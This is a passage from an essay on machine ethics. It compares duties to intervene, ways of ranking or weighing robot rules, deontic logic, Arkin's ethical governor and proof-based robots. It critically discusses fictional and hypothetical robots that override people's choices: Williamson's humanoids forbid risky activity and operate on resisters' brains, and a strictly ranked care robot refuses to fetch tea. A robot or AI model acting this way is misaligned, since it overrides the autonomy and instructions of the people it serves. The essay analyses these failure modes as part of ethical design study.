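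| Human safety | The person walks towards the dangerous table while the robot heads for the other. | Blocked the person, ending up nearer the danger than the person did |
| Safety before obedience | As above, but the person has ordered the robot to the other table. | Blocked the person, then carried out the order |

The 2016 scoring explains the second result. Because there is an order, only the person's score counts. The person is standing still, so every action has the same value, and the governor does not intervene and lets the order stand. The third and fourth results depended partly on the top speeds the experimenters set, which were 3 centimetres a second for the person and 8 for the robot. At equal speeds, the robot would have had fewer chances to get in the person's way.

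In another test in the 2016 paper, two people each walked toward a different dangerous table. The sensible plan was to stop whoever was closest to danger and then try to reach the other. The robot went for the slower person, who was further from danger. It added the two people's safety scores and looked for the best single action, so it never evaluated a plan with two rescues in a row. Vanderelst and Winfield hadn't foreseen this, even though they wrote the rule themselves and it is only a few lines long. They proposed formal verification as the remedy, and *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a similar interception scenario as a test case for it.

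### The case for a duty to step in

These experiments show that a robot can carry out a duty to intervene in a small arena with one known danger. Whether robots should have such a duty is a moral question. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. Harm is just as bad for the person who suffers it whether a robot caused it or stood by.
2. The robot can predict that someone will come to harm if it does nothing.
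3. It has an action that would prevent the harm.
4. That action would cost less than the harm.
5. Anyone who can prevent harm at a lower cost ought to do so.

The robot therefore ought to step in. The fourth premise seems easier for a robot to satisfy than for a human rescuer, because a robot has no life to lose.

The robots in "Little Lost Robot" mistakenly treat a slight chance that a man will lose track of time as if it meant he would die. A designer could fix this by requiring a minimum probability of harm before a robot steps in, though someone would have to choose that minimum.

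Moor's robot that roams the world preventing injuries is a harder case, because all five premises may be true of it. The fifth premise sets no limit on distance or number, and a robot, unlike a human rescuer, doesn't get tired.

The philosopher Tom Sorell, writing in The Conversation, objects that a duty to rescue people can override their own choices. Falling is an everyday hazard for people over 65, but an older woman may reasonably prefer the risk of a fall to constant monitoring, and go for a steep walk. A robot that let her go would break the First Law, yet many people want care robots so that they can keep running their own lives.

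One reading of Sorell's objection is that the fourth premise leaves out her loss of independence. A designer could then give independence a score and add it to the others, but a large enough danger would always outweigh it, and the robot would still do the weighing. Moor offers a stronger version when he separates being competent to make a decision from being the right one to make it. A robot might know what someone should eat for her next meal, and she could still justifiably want to choose for herself. On this view, the fifth premise is false, because it is sometimes not the robot's place to prevent harm to a competent adult.

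Jack Williamson imagined what would happen if robots ignored this objection. Astounding Science Fiction printed his novelette "With Folded Hands" in July 1947, four months after the magazine published "Little Lost Robot". In the story, small black machines called humanoids arrive in a town. Their motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They work free of charge and soon run everything. They forbid any activity that might be dangerous and watch everyone closely. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains, which leaves them happy. The inventor of the humanoids built them after his discoveries led to a war that destroyed his planet. He tries to stop them, and they operate on him too.

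William H. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, reads the story as a reply to Asimov's kindly robots rather than a return to the earlier murderous ones. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing the two writers, both worlds start from the same basic rules. Asimov's version is more worrying in one respect, because his Laws put protecting people above obeying them, while Williamson's motto leaves that priority open. "Leave me alone" is an order, so it falls under the Second Law, and the First Law overrides it. The men at the space station discovered this when they ordered the robots out of the gamma fields.

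### Limits by role, severity and consent

Defenders of a duty to intervene can answer by narrowing it, most simply by tying it to the robot's job. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) gives the example of a robot looking after a small child. The robot might be right to push him over to keep him from running in front of a speeding car. It should also stop him climbing a bookcase, though a passing delivery robot should not intervene. Vanderelst and Winfield favour specialised rules of this kind because it is easier to state what makes a good driver than what makes a good person.

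If a robot's duty to help is limited to its role, Moor's robot can stay at home, but the delivery robot can also roll past a stranger lying unconscious in the road. That seems wrong, especially when helping might take no more than a phone call. So the duty probably has to widen as the danger becomes graver and more immediate.

The definition of harm affects how far a duty to step in extends. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) describes an automatic process for criticising and amending rules for robots. One rule covered only physical harm, and the process amended it to include psychological and emotional harm and to give priority to the most severe and immediate harm. The broader definition improves a rule about what a robot may do to people, but it is risky in a rule about when a robot must step in, because a duty to prevent emotional harm gives the robot a reason to interfere in every unhappy marriage.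 Ranking cases by severity determines which the robot should address first, but doesn't set a threshold below which it should not intervene.

A robot needs a threshold for deciding when to step in. Vanderelst and Winfield discuss a rule that Anderson and Anderson proposed for a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot accepts her decision as long as the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below a set level. Otherwise, it keeps reminding her. A health worker can supply the estimates of benefit and harm. This robot only gives reminders, even when the stakes are high. A designer could set a much higher threshold for blocking someone's way than for speaking to them.

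Consent is the most direct answer to Sorell and Williamson, and people in care homes seem to want it. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) reports what several groups, including residents, relatives and care staff, thought a robot should do when a resident refuses to go to a therapy session. All the groups thought the resident's decision should stand, though all except the residents also emphasised that the robot should first try to motivate the person. But when staff cannot find a resident afterwards, one response was that "safety comes first". *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, quotes Sharkey and Sharkey's warning that restraining people to keep them from harm could lead to "authoritarian robotics".

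Consent counts only if the person knows about the danger. H had no information about the hole, so A wasn't overriding any decision to fall into it. With a human being, the robot could have shouted a warning. Neither the e-puck nor the NAO had this option, although the NAO could speak. A warning gives people the chance to stop by themselves, and if they walk on, the robot has some evidence of what they want. Some apparent conflicts between safety and freedom arise only because the designer gave the robot no option except to block the person's path.

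Consent also requires competence, which a robot would have to judge from outward signs. Under Sorell's rule, neither robots nor relatives should stop competent adults who risk only minor injury, or tell others what they are doing. If the woman on the living-room carpet says clearly that she has slipped, that her wrist is sore and that nobody is to be called, then on Sorell's view the robot should not call anyone, whatever her daughter has told it. If she says the same thing in slurred speech, the robot should call, because she may be having a stroke, which is not a minor injury, and may not be competent to refuse.

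## Ranking the rules: strict priority, weighing and deadlock

A robot that followed Asimov's Laws would call for help in both cases, because even a sore wrist is a harm and preventing harm outranks obedience. Engineers have two standard ways to combine a robot's rules. They can rank the rules strictly, as the wording of Asimov's Laws does, or weigh them against each other, as the robot brains in his stories do.

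### Strict ranking and weighing

Both methods start from scores. For each action *a* it could take, the robot estimates how badly *a* would break each rule. These scores are *s*₁(*a*), *s*₂(*a*) and so on, with the most important rule first. Lower scores are better.

Engineers also call strict ranking lexicographic, because it works the way a dictionary orders words. To compare two actions, the robot goes down the list of rules until it reaches one on which their scores differ. The action with the lower score there is better, whatever the scores further down. Formally, *a* beats *b* if there is a *k* such that

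*s*ᵢ(*a*) = *s*ᵢ(*b*) for every *i* < *k*, and *s*ₖ(*a*) < *s*ₖ(*b*).

To weigh the rules instead, engineers give each one a weight *w*ᵢ, and the robot takes the action with the lowest total:

*w*₁*s*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*s*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ(*a*).

In a weighted cost function, the weights determine how much the robot will violate one rule to reduce violation of another. If the top rule has a weight of 100 and the next a weight of 1, the robot will break the top rule by one extra unit if that reduces violation of the next by more than 100 units. Under strict ranking, no reduction on a lower rule can make up for even the smallest extra violation of a higher one.

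### Why Speedy runs in circles

In "Runaround", the engineers Powell and Donovan arrive on Mercury to reopen a mining station. The photocells that protect them from the sun are failing, and repairing the cells requires selenium. Donovan sends the robot Speedy to a selenium pool 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not returned and is running in a rough circle around the pool. When the men get close enough to talk to it, it seems drunk and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

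Powell works out the cause. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law potential was weak. Speedy is a new model, "as expensive as a battleship", so its makers had strengthened the Third Law. Carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, is seeping out near the pool, so the danger grows as Speedy approaches. At a certain distance the Second and Third Law potentials cancel.

In an example with invented numbers, the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a constant strength of 2, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 8/*r*, where *r* is the distance to the pool in miles. At 8 miles the push is 1, so Speedy advances, and at 2 miles it is 4, so Speedy retreats. The two forces balance at 4 miles, and the stronger one brings Speedy back whenever it strays from that distance. They balance at every point on the 4-mile circle, so Speedy can run around it indefinitely.

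The men try to drive Speedy out by throwing jars of oxalic acid behind it, which gives off more carbon monoxide in the heat. If this raises the push to 12/*r*, the balance point moves from 4 miles to 6. Speedy backs away, then returns to its circle when the gas drifts off. A firmer order at the start, with a pull of 4, would have moved the balance point in to 2 miles. Powell then walks out into the sunlight and calls to Speedy that he is dying. The First Law potential overwhelms the other two, and Speedy carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and it is back in 42 minutes.

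If Speedy had ranked the Laws strictly, it would never have circled. It would have walked on into the gas, to its destruction if necessary, because obedience comes before self-preservation. Donovan's tone and the strengthened Third Law would have made no difference. By the wording of the Laws, Speedy was disobedient. Powell explains that an order normally sets up a higher potential than danger does. In those cases, weighing gives the same result as ranking. The results differed here because the makers had strengthened a lower rule and Donovan had happened to weaken a higher one.

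Strict ranking might not have saved the men either, since Speedy could have corroded away at the pool before bringing back any selenium. Donovan should have told Speedy that the men would die without it, so that the First Law applied from the start.

Weighing doesn't have to end in deadlock. Speedy gets stuck because it balances a push against a pull at every step and never compares whole trips. If it scored whole trips, it would either fetch the selenium or stay at the station. Circling is worse than both, because Speedy brings nothing back and still corrodes, and is limping by the end. Engineers have also steered cars by pushes and pulls. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, mention controllers based on electrical fields and "virtual bumpers". A machine steered this way can stall wherever the forces cancel. The e-puck that dithered between two rescues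 had a different problem because it kept making new choices and dropping the old ones.

### When the top rule takes over

A strict ranking can leave the lower rules with no effect. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers reading the First Law as an instruction to minimise the probability of any human coming to harm. He argues that the other Laws would then be redundant, because the robot can always find some action that changes this probability by a microscopic amount.

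A strictly ranked robot almost never consults the Second Law, because it does so only when two actions tie on the First, and two different actions almost never carry exactly the same probability of harm. Suppose the owner of a home-care robot asks for a cup of tea. Carrying hot tea might have a one-in-a-million chance of scalding her, while standing guard beside the smoke alarm makes her very slightly safer. The robot therefore stands beside the smoke alarm instead of bringing the tea, and repeating the request doesn't change the result.

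Engineers who plan routes for cars have the same difficulty. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two paths with scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first path wins because its score on the first rule is 0.001 lower, a difference that could easily be an error in the estimate, even though it is fifty times worse on the second rule.

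Bostrom's objection works only if the First Law is an instruction to minimise the probability of harm. A designer can instead read it as a constraint that no action may carry more than a certain probability of harm. Many actions will meet that constraint, and the robot can choose among them by the Second Law, so it can obey an order to make tea. But Asimov's wording allows no risk. The constraint also doesn't answer Bostrom's question of how a robot should balance a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many. Both risks fall under the First Law, so ranking it above the other laws doesn't help.

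### Three ways past a fallen branch

A small example shows how much a car's choice depends on the ranking method. The car has to get past a fallen branch. It can cross a solid line (A), drive over the branch and damage itself (B), or squeeze past on the legal side, close to a pedestrian (C). The scores are invented, and the weights are 1000 for harm to people, 10 for damage and 1 for breaking traffic rules.

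| Path | Harm to people | Damage | Traffic rules | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under strict ranking, the car rejects C for its harm score, then B for its damage, and takes A. Under the weights, it takes C. The weight on harm is 1000, and it would have to exceed 3000 for the car to choose A. If the harm in C were 0.000001, the weight would have to exceed three million. For any fixed list of actions, engineers can find weights that reproduce the strict ranking, but no one set of weights works for every list. Halder and colleagues point out that when scores can vary continuously, generally no single-number score of any kind reproduces a lexicographic order.

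The car also takes C if it ranks strictly but ignores differences in harm of less than 0.01. All three paths then tie on the first rule, B loses on damage, and C beats A on traffic rules. Whether this is sensible depends on what 0.001 stands for. Crossing a solid line seems excessive to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bruise, but if 0.001 is the chance of a death, a car that made this choice once a day would kill somebody about once every three years.

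Ignoring small differences can also leave the car with no best option. Suppose three other paths cause no damage: D scores (0, 0, 2), E scores (0.006, 0, 1) and F scores (0.012, 0, 0). E beats D because their harm scores are within 0.01 and E breaks fewer traffic rules. F beats E for the same reason. But D beats F because their harm scores differ by more than 0.01. Designers can avoid this loop by comparing each path's harm score with a fixed threshold rather than with the other paths' scores. If any harm up to 0.01 counts as zero, D and E tie on harm and F is worse, so E wins because it breaks fewer traffic rules than D.

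### Asimov's ranking rewritten for cars

Gerdes and Thornton use both costs and constraints, and match each to a school of moral philosophy. Cost functions resemble consequentialism, which judges an action by its results. Constraints resemble deontological ethics, which judges it by rules. Their example of a cost function adds up a car's squared distance from its intended path and its changes in steering angle:

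*J* = *C*₁ Σ *e*(*i*)² + *C*₂ Σ |*δ*(*j* + 1) − *δ*(*j*)|.

Here *e*(*i*) is the distance from the path at moment *i*, and *δ*(*j*) is the steering angle at moment *j*. A larger *C*₂ gives a smoother ride but lets the car drift further from the path. This weighting is reasonable for trading accuracy against comfort, but poor for protecting pedestrians. Engineers could weight a collision a million times as heavily as a jerk of the wheel, but such unequal weights can cause mathematical problems that make the car steer erratically. Gerdes and Thornton therefore make avoiding collisions a constraint.

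Sometimes no action meets every constraint. To deal with this, engineers add slack variables, which let the car break a constraint at a very high cost. The constraint holds whenever it can, and otherwise the car breaks it by as little as possible. By setting a different cost for each constraint, engineers can also rank them. Gerdes and Thornton propose this ranking, modelled on Asimov's:

1. An automated vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
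2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding this would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding this would break the first or second rule.

Gerdes and Thornton's rules drop Asimov's words "harm" and "injure" because a car can classify objects far more easily than it can predict injuries. The rules also drop the duty to prevent harm, so the car must not start a collision but needn't drive into the path of one to save somebody. Gerdes and Thornton accept that these rules will sometimes give a worse result overall, for instance when a minor injury to a pedestrian would be less bad for society than serious damage to property.

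Because the ranking rests on slack penalties, it is really a set of weights, and a large enough violation of a lower rule can outweigh a small violation of a higher one. Suppose the penalty for each metre per second of impact speed is 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 10 for hitting a vehicle. A car that can't avoid both would hit a pedestrian at 1 metre per second (100 points) rather than a vehicle at 12 (120 points). The first rule forbids that choice, although the pedestrian might be hurt less than the people in the other vehicle.

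Gerdes and Thornton consider adding traffic laws as a fourth rule, but prefer to treat them as costs, since this is roughly how people treat them. For example, drivers cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked van. In their simulations, a car on a two-lane road meets an obstacle that blocks its lane. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops, can't go on, and becomes a second obstacle. This is a deadlock like Speedy's, but it is caused by rules that are too rigid. If crossing the line has a low cost, as it might where overtaking is legal, the car passes on the left, and the constraint against collisions keeps it from pulling out in front of oncoming traffic. If the other lane is too dangerous, the car can use the shoulder.

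More recent planners use the same division. In *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic* (2026), the essential safety requirements are hard constraints. The planner ranks the paths that meet them by safety margin, then by lane permission, then by comfort, and lastly by energy use and progress. The car can't save fuel by driving closer to the vehicle in front than its margin allows.

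### Rulebooks

All these rankings put every rule, or group of rules, above or below every other. But a car's designers may not have decided whether staying in lane matters more than leaving a wide gap beside a parked car. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe rulebooks, which they developed for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial ranking, in which one rule can rank above another, two can rank equally, or the designers can leave their order open.

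Each rule measures how badly an outcome breaks it. A speed-limit rule might multiply the time the car spent above 45 km/h by the most it exceeded the limit. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes. No situation is impossible under a rulebook, because the car takes the least terrible outcome even when all of them are terrible.

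Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* scores better. When the rules form a single list, this is the lexicographic order. When they don't, neither of two outcomes may be better. In one of the team's examples, a stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and the car has four options:

- *a*: stop behind it
- *b*: squeeze past without leaving the lane
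- *c*: cross the lane line and leave a wide gap
- *d*: do the same by a longer route

The rule against getting stuck is at the top and the rule about path length is at the bottom. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, in no set order. Option *a* is then the worst, and *c* beats *d* because it is shorter, but neither *b* nor *c* beats the other. If the developers later put clearance above lane keeping, the car takes *c*, and if they do the reverse, it takes *b*. Censi and colleagues prove that settling an open order in this way, or adding a new rule at the bottom, never overturns a preference the rulebook already contains. A regulator could therefore set the top rules and let manufacturers complete the rulebook.

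They also tested a collision that the car couldn't avoid. They gave a Renault Zoe's planner false data showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards it. The Zoe was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. When the planner treated all collisions as equally bad, it swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When it treated collisions that were the car's own fault as worse than those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. That ranking favours the manufacturer over the people in both vehicles, because the car accepts a harder impact to avoid being at fault.

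In 2019 nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups.

### Finding the least violation

A car with a ranked list of rules has to find the best path in a fraction of a second. The usual method is to find the lowest score any path can achieve on the top rule, make that score a constraint, and then do the same for the next rule. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes this method for robot arms on moving bases. Each rule adds an optimisation problem. *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) attributes the absence of ranked preferences from most real-time systems to the computation they require.

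Halder and colleagues found a way to do it in one step, with a planner that takes over when no path satisfies every rule. The planner groups violations of each rule into a few levels, so driving 0.5 or 1 km/h over the limit might count as the same level and 10 km/h over as a higher one. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. Avoiding collisions ranks first (levels 0 to 1), making progress second (0 to 6), and keeping in lane third (0 to 3).

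| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The totals in the last column give the same order of paths as strict ranking. The lane score never exceeds 3, so a weight of 4 is enough to put progress above it. The weighted progress score and the lane score together never exceed 27, so a weight of 32 is enough to put collisions above both. Halder and colleagues get this effect by bit-shifting, which gives each rule its own block of binary digits within a single number. An ordinary optimiser can then minimise that number.

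The levels bring back some of the problems of tolerances. If two paths fall into the same level on a high rule, a lower rule decides between them, and this can reverse the original order. With only two levels for collisions, a scrape and a fatal crash count the same, so a car that can't avoid crashing would choose between them by how much progress it makes. A rule based on kinetic energy, with more levels, would avoid this. Halder and colleagues keep a separate level for no violation, so their method would still choose A at the fallen branch.

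Ranking the rules can't help a car that detects a conflict too late. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road. The car may comply with every rule until it is nearly at a traffic sign, when it no longer has room to finish overtaking or to drop back. Its planner compares the paths correctly at every step but doesn't look far enough ahead.

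### One ranking, four answers

So far the scores have described outcomes, but a car has to choose before it knows the outcome. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a risk measure, such as the average or the worst case, and a threshold. If *ρ* is the risk of breaking the rule and *γ* is the threshold, the score is *ρ* − *γ*, or zero if that is negative. Wongpiromsarn proves that, because the threshold is fixed, loops like D, E and F cannot arise. The threshold also answers Bostrom's objection, because once the risk of breaking a high rule is below it, the lower rules can affect the choice.

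In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions ranks first and keeping in lane second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both, in no fixed order. The collision score is the square of the impact speed.

| Action | Chance of collision | Collision score if one happens | Lower rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
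| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Brake gently | 1% | 175 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | – | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keep going, 1 metre out of lane | 0 | – | Lane keeping |

Even with human safety ranked first, as nearly everybody would rank it, any of the four actions can come out best. If the designers accept a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps going. If they don't, it brakes hard, or moves over if the lane rule tolerates a deviation of 1 metre. If they look only at the worst case, accept a collision score of 175 and don't tolerate the deviation, it brakes gently. Gentle braking is a strange choice, since it cuts the impact speed only from 15 to about 13 metres per second and makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross.

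*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) adds a way to search for the best policy when engineers can measure a policy's risk only by testing it, for instance in a simulator. The method assumes a known limit on how fast risk can change as the policy changes. If a policy has a risk of 0.05, and the limit allows a change of at most 0.02 within a certain range of it, every policy in that range has a risk between 0.03 and 0.07. The algorithm can discard the whole range if it has already found a policy with a risk of 0.02 and the threshold is below 0.02. It can stop at any time and report how far its answer could be from the best one. Wongpiromsarn tried it on a simulated car merging onto a highway, with rules about collisions, braking by the car behind, following distance and comfort. The guarantee depends on the assumed limit being correct, and engineers would have to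 establish that limit for a real car.

### Who sets the ranking, and who can check it

Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. They regard only the place of human safety at the top as beyond discussion. Gerdes and Thornton likewise hope that programmers, regulators and road users will discuss priorities openly. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, offers its own rankings only as baselines, because different driving situations need different ones, and proposes using data to adjust them automatically. Data on how people drive is a reasonable guide to how wide a gap to leave beside a parked car, but a bad guide to whether fault should outrank the force of a crash, because driving habits don't show what people would accept on reflection.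 Regulators would also have to set the thresholds and risk measures, because if they fixed only the ranking, a manufacturer could still choose any of the four actions in Wongpiromsarn's example.

An auditor can check a strictly ranked decision by finding the highest rule on which the chosen action and a rejected one differ. For A and C at the fallen branch, that rule is harm to people, with scores of 0 and 0.001. A weighted decision takes more work because every rule contributes to the total. The auditor has to recompute the totals and then see how far each weight could move before the choice changed. The weight for harm could move from 1000 to 3000. Halder and colleagues add that suitable weights vary by situation and that people easily misread them. For a rulebook with thresholds, the auditor also needs each threshold and risk measure, and a record of how the developers settled any order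 that the regulator left open. Wongpiromsarn argues that a company with this information can trace a choice to particular rules and explain it to a regulator.

These checks all take the scores as given. If the car's software mistook the pedestrian for a post, it would have recorded a harm score of 0 for C, and the car would have taken C under every method. To find that mistake, the auditor would need the camera footage as well as the record of the decision.

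## Obligation, permission and prohibition: rules written in logic

Asimov's Laws use words like "may not" and "must". A score can steer a robot away from an action, but it doesn't record whether the action is forbidden or only undesirable. Deontic logic deals with what someone ought to do, may do and must not do. Several research groups have used it to write rules that a robot's software can reason from.

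### "Ought", "may" and "must not"

Deontic logic adds three symbols to ordinary logic. If *p* is a statement such as "the robot knocks", then O*p* means that *p* ought to be true, P*p* that it is permitted and F*p* that it is forbidden. O is the usual symbol for obligation, and logicians often read it as "it ought to be the case that", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic*. The other two can be defined using O, since F*p* is the same as O(not *p*) and P*p* means that O(not *p*) is false.

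To give O a precise meaning, logicians imagine every way the world could go and pick out the ideal worlds, where everyone does as they should. O*p* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world. Two principles follow:

- If O*p* and O(if *p* then *q*), then O*q*.
- O*p* and O(not *p*) are never both true, since *p* cannot be both true and false in an ideal world.

The opening words of the First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being, then become

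∀*x* (Human(*x*) → F Injures(robot, *x*)).

The formula means that for every *x*, if *x* is a human being, the robot must not injure *x*. Given the fact Human(Anna), a program can infer that the robot must not injure Anna. But the formula doesn't define "human" or "injures", so other software has to determine when each applies.

A robot can use such formulas to filter its actions. In *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026), the permissions, obligations and prohibitions together determine which actions are acceptable in each situation. If none is acceptable, the rules contain an unresolved conflict. The designer also has to choose a default for actions that no rule mentions. Permitting them may let the robot do something terrible that nobody thought to forbid, but forbidding them may make it freeze whenever something unforeseen happens.

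Another person's permission can also restrict the robot. If a care-home resident's permission to go for a walk is a protected liberty, the robot is prohibited from interfering with her walk. This prohibition would stop a robot from keeping Sorell's older woman off steep paths.

### The robot that didn't fetch the medicine

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found a set of ordinary instructions that this logic cannot handle. His example was a man who ought to help his neighbours. In a robot version, a patient is asleep and her medicine is due. The robot should announce itself to wake her if it brings the medicine, but not if it comes without it. Let *f* stand for "the robot fetches the medicine" and *a* for "the robot announces itself".

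| | Rule or fact | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot ought to fetch the medicine. | O*f* |
| 2 | It ought to be that, if the robot fetches it, it announces itself. | O(*f* → *a*) |
| 3 | If the robot does not fetch it, it ought not to announce itself. | not *f* → O(not *a*) |
| 4 | The robot does not fetch it. | not *f* |

A nurse could sensibly give all three rules, and the fourth line may be true because the lift has broken down. Yet they lead to a contradiction:

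- By the first principle, lines 1 and 2 give O*a*: the robot ought to announce itself.
- Lines 3 and 4 give O(not *a*): it ought not to announce itself.
- By the second principle, these cannot both be true.

In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot's software could go on to prove that it ought to injure the patient.

Rewording the rules doesn't help, because either change makes one of the nurse's rules redundant. If line 3 becomes O(not *f* → not *a*), it follows from line 1 alone. The robot fetches the medicine in every ideal world, so any statement beginning "if it does not fetch the medicine" is trivially true there, even one that ends "it sets fire to the kitchen". If line 2 becomes *f* → O*a*, it follows from line 4 alone, because an ordinary "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false.

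Line 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The logicians van der Torre and Tan explain that such an obligation applies only if someone has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* (2022) gives the example "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her". Robots need many such rules because they often fail to do what they should.

One repair is to make the condition part of the obligation. O(*q* | *p*) means that *q* holds in the best of the worlds where *p* is true. Line 2 becomes O(*a* | *f*) and line 3 becomes O(not *a* | not *f*). In the best worlds overall, the robot brings the medicine and announces itself. In the best worlds where it doesn't bring the medicine, it doesn't announce itself. These statements are about different sets of worlds, so they don't conflict, and a robot that has failed to bring the medicine can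 follow the second. It must still determine whether the failure is final, because it should bring the medicine if somebody fixes the lift in time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists repairs that add time to the logic.

### Permission to fire

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology used obligations and prohibitions to control a weapon. Their ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that the governor is generally credited as the first working system of ethical reasoning in a machine.

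The governor turns information about the situation into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with two lists of rules. One list contains prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The other contains obligations to attack, which come from the mission orders. The governor allows lethal force only if at least one obligation applies and no prohibition does.

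Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it has authority to attack. The governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, the drone finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. A rule requires it to attack convoys and no prohibition applies, so the governor searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least collateral damage. It finds a combination that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The governor therefore uses logic to determine whether the drone may attack and something like a cost function to choose how.

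The governor lets the drone fire only when an obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. If no obligation covers the situation, the drone holds its fire, even if the relevant prohibition is missing too. It could still attack if an obligation applies and the prohibition is missing, for instance because nobody listed schools as forbidden targets. Doing nothing by default is good for a weapon, but a home-care robot built the same way would leave a fallen owner on the floor unless a rule required it to help.

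The team also assumed that the drone could identify its targets accurately. Dennis and Fisher point out that the test scenarios supplied this information in advance. If the drone mistook a wedding party for soldiers, the governor would apply its rules correctly to the wrong facts. Arkin explained in *Communications of the ACM* that the wider design also includes a "responsibility advisor" with a negative override, which works like a big red button. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a later work by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a method for assessing whether such a weapon is legally and ethically ready for use.

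In 2017, Shim and Arkin adapted the governor to help protect the relationship between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers. The disease can make a patient's face hard to read, which can strain that relationship. Their version detects signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and responds with a remark or a gesture.

### Acting only on a proof

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello proposed that a robot should perform an action only if it can prove the action is permissible. The robot should also perform every relevant obligatory action, except where actions tie or conflict.

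The developers first choose an ethical code and write it in a deontic logic. They add general truths, such as those about the order of events in time, and facts about the robot's surroundings, such as a hospital's floor plan. The robot's software then looks for a proof that a proposed action is permissible. Bringsjord and colleagues don't favour any particular code. They mention Asimov's Laws as a simple but surprisingly subtle one, and suggest that a hospital could judge doses of painkillers by their consequences but mercy killing by strict rules.

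They argue mainly that a proof is a better reason to trust a robot than testing is. A robot can pass every test and still fail in the next case, whereas a proof covers every case that meets its premises. This matters most where mistakes are fatal, and their worked example is a robot in an intensive care unit that can end a patient's life.

A proof guarantees its conclusion only if its premises are true, however, and the robot may not find a proof in time. For the richer logics that such a code needs, no algorithm can always determine whether a statement is provable, so a search may go on forever. Bringsjord and colleagues would have the software consult a human when it cannot settle a question. There is time for that when planning next week's surgery, but not when a patient has stopped breathing. In intensive care, waiting for an answer may itself be impermissible, so a robot that acts only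 on proofs also needs a proof that it may wait.

In 2006 they thought machines would be unable to work directly with natural language for the foreseeable future. Language models now can, but their ability to process a rule in English doesn't prove anything about how they will behave.

### Learning the balance from ethicists

Arkin's and Bringsjord's methods require someone to write the rules. Susan and Michael Anderson, who reject the Three Laws as a basis for machine ethics, start with ethicists' judgments about particular cases and use a program, GenEth, to search for the principle behind them.

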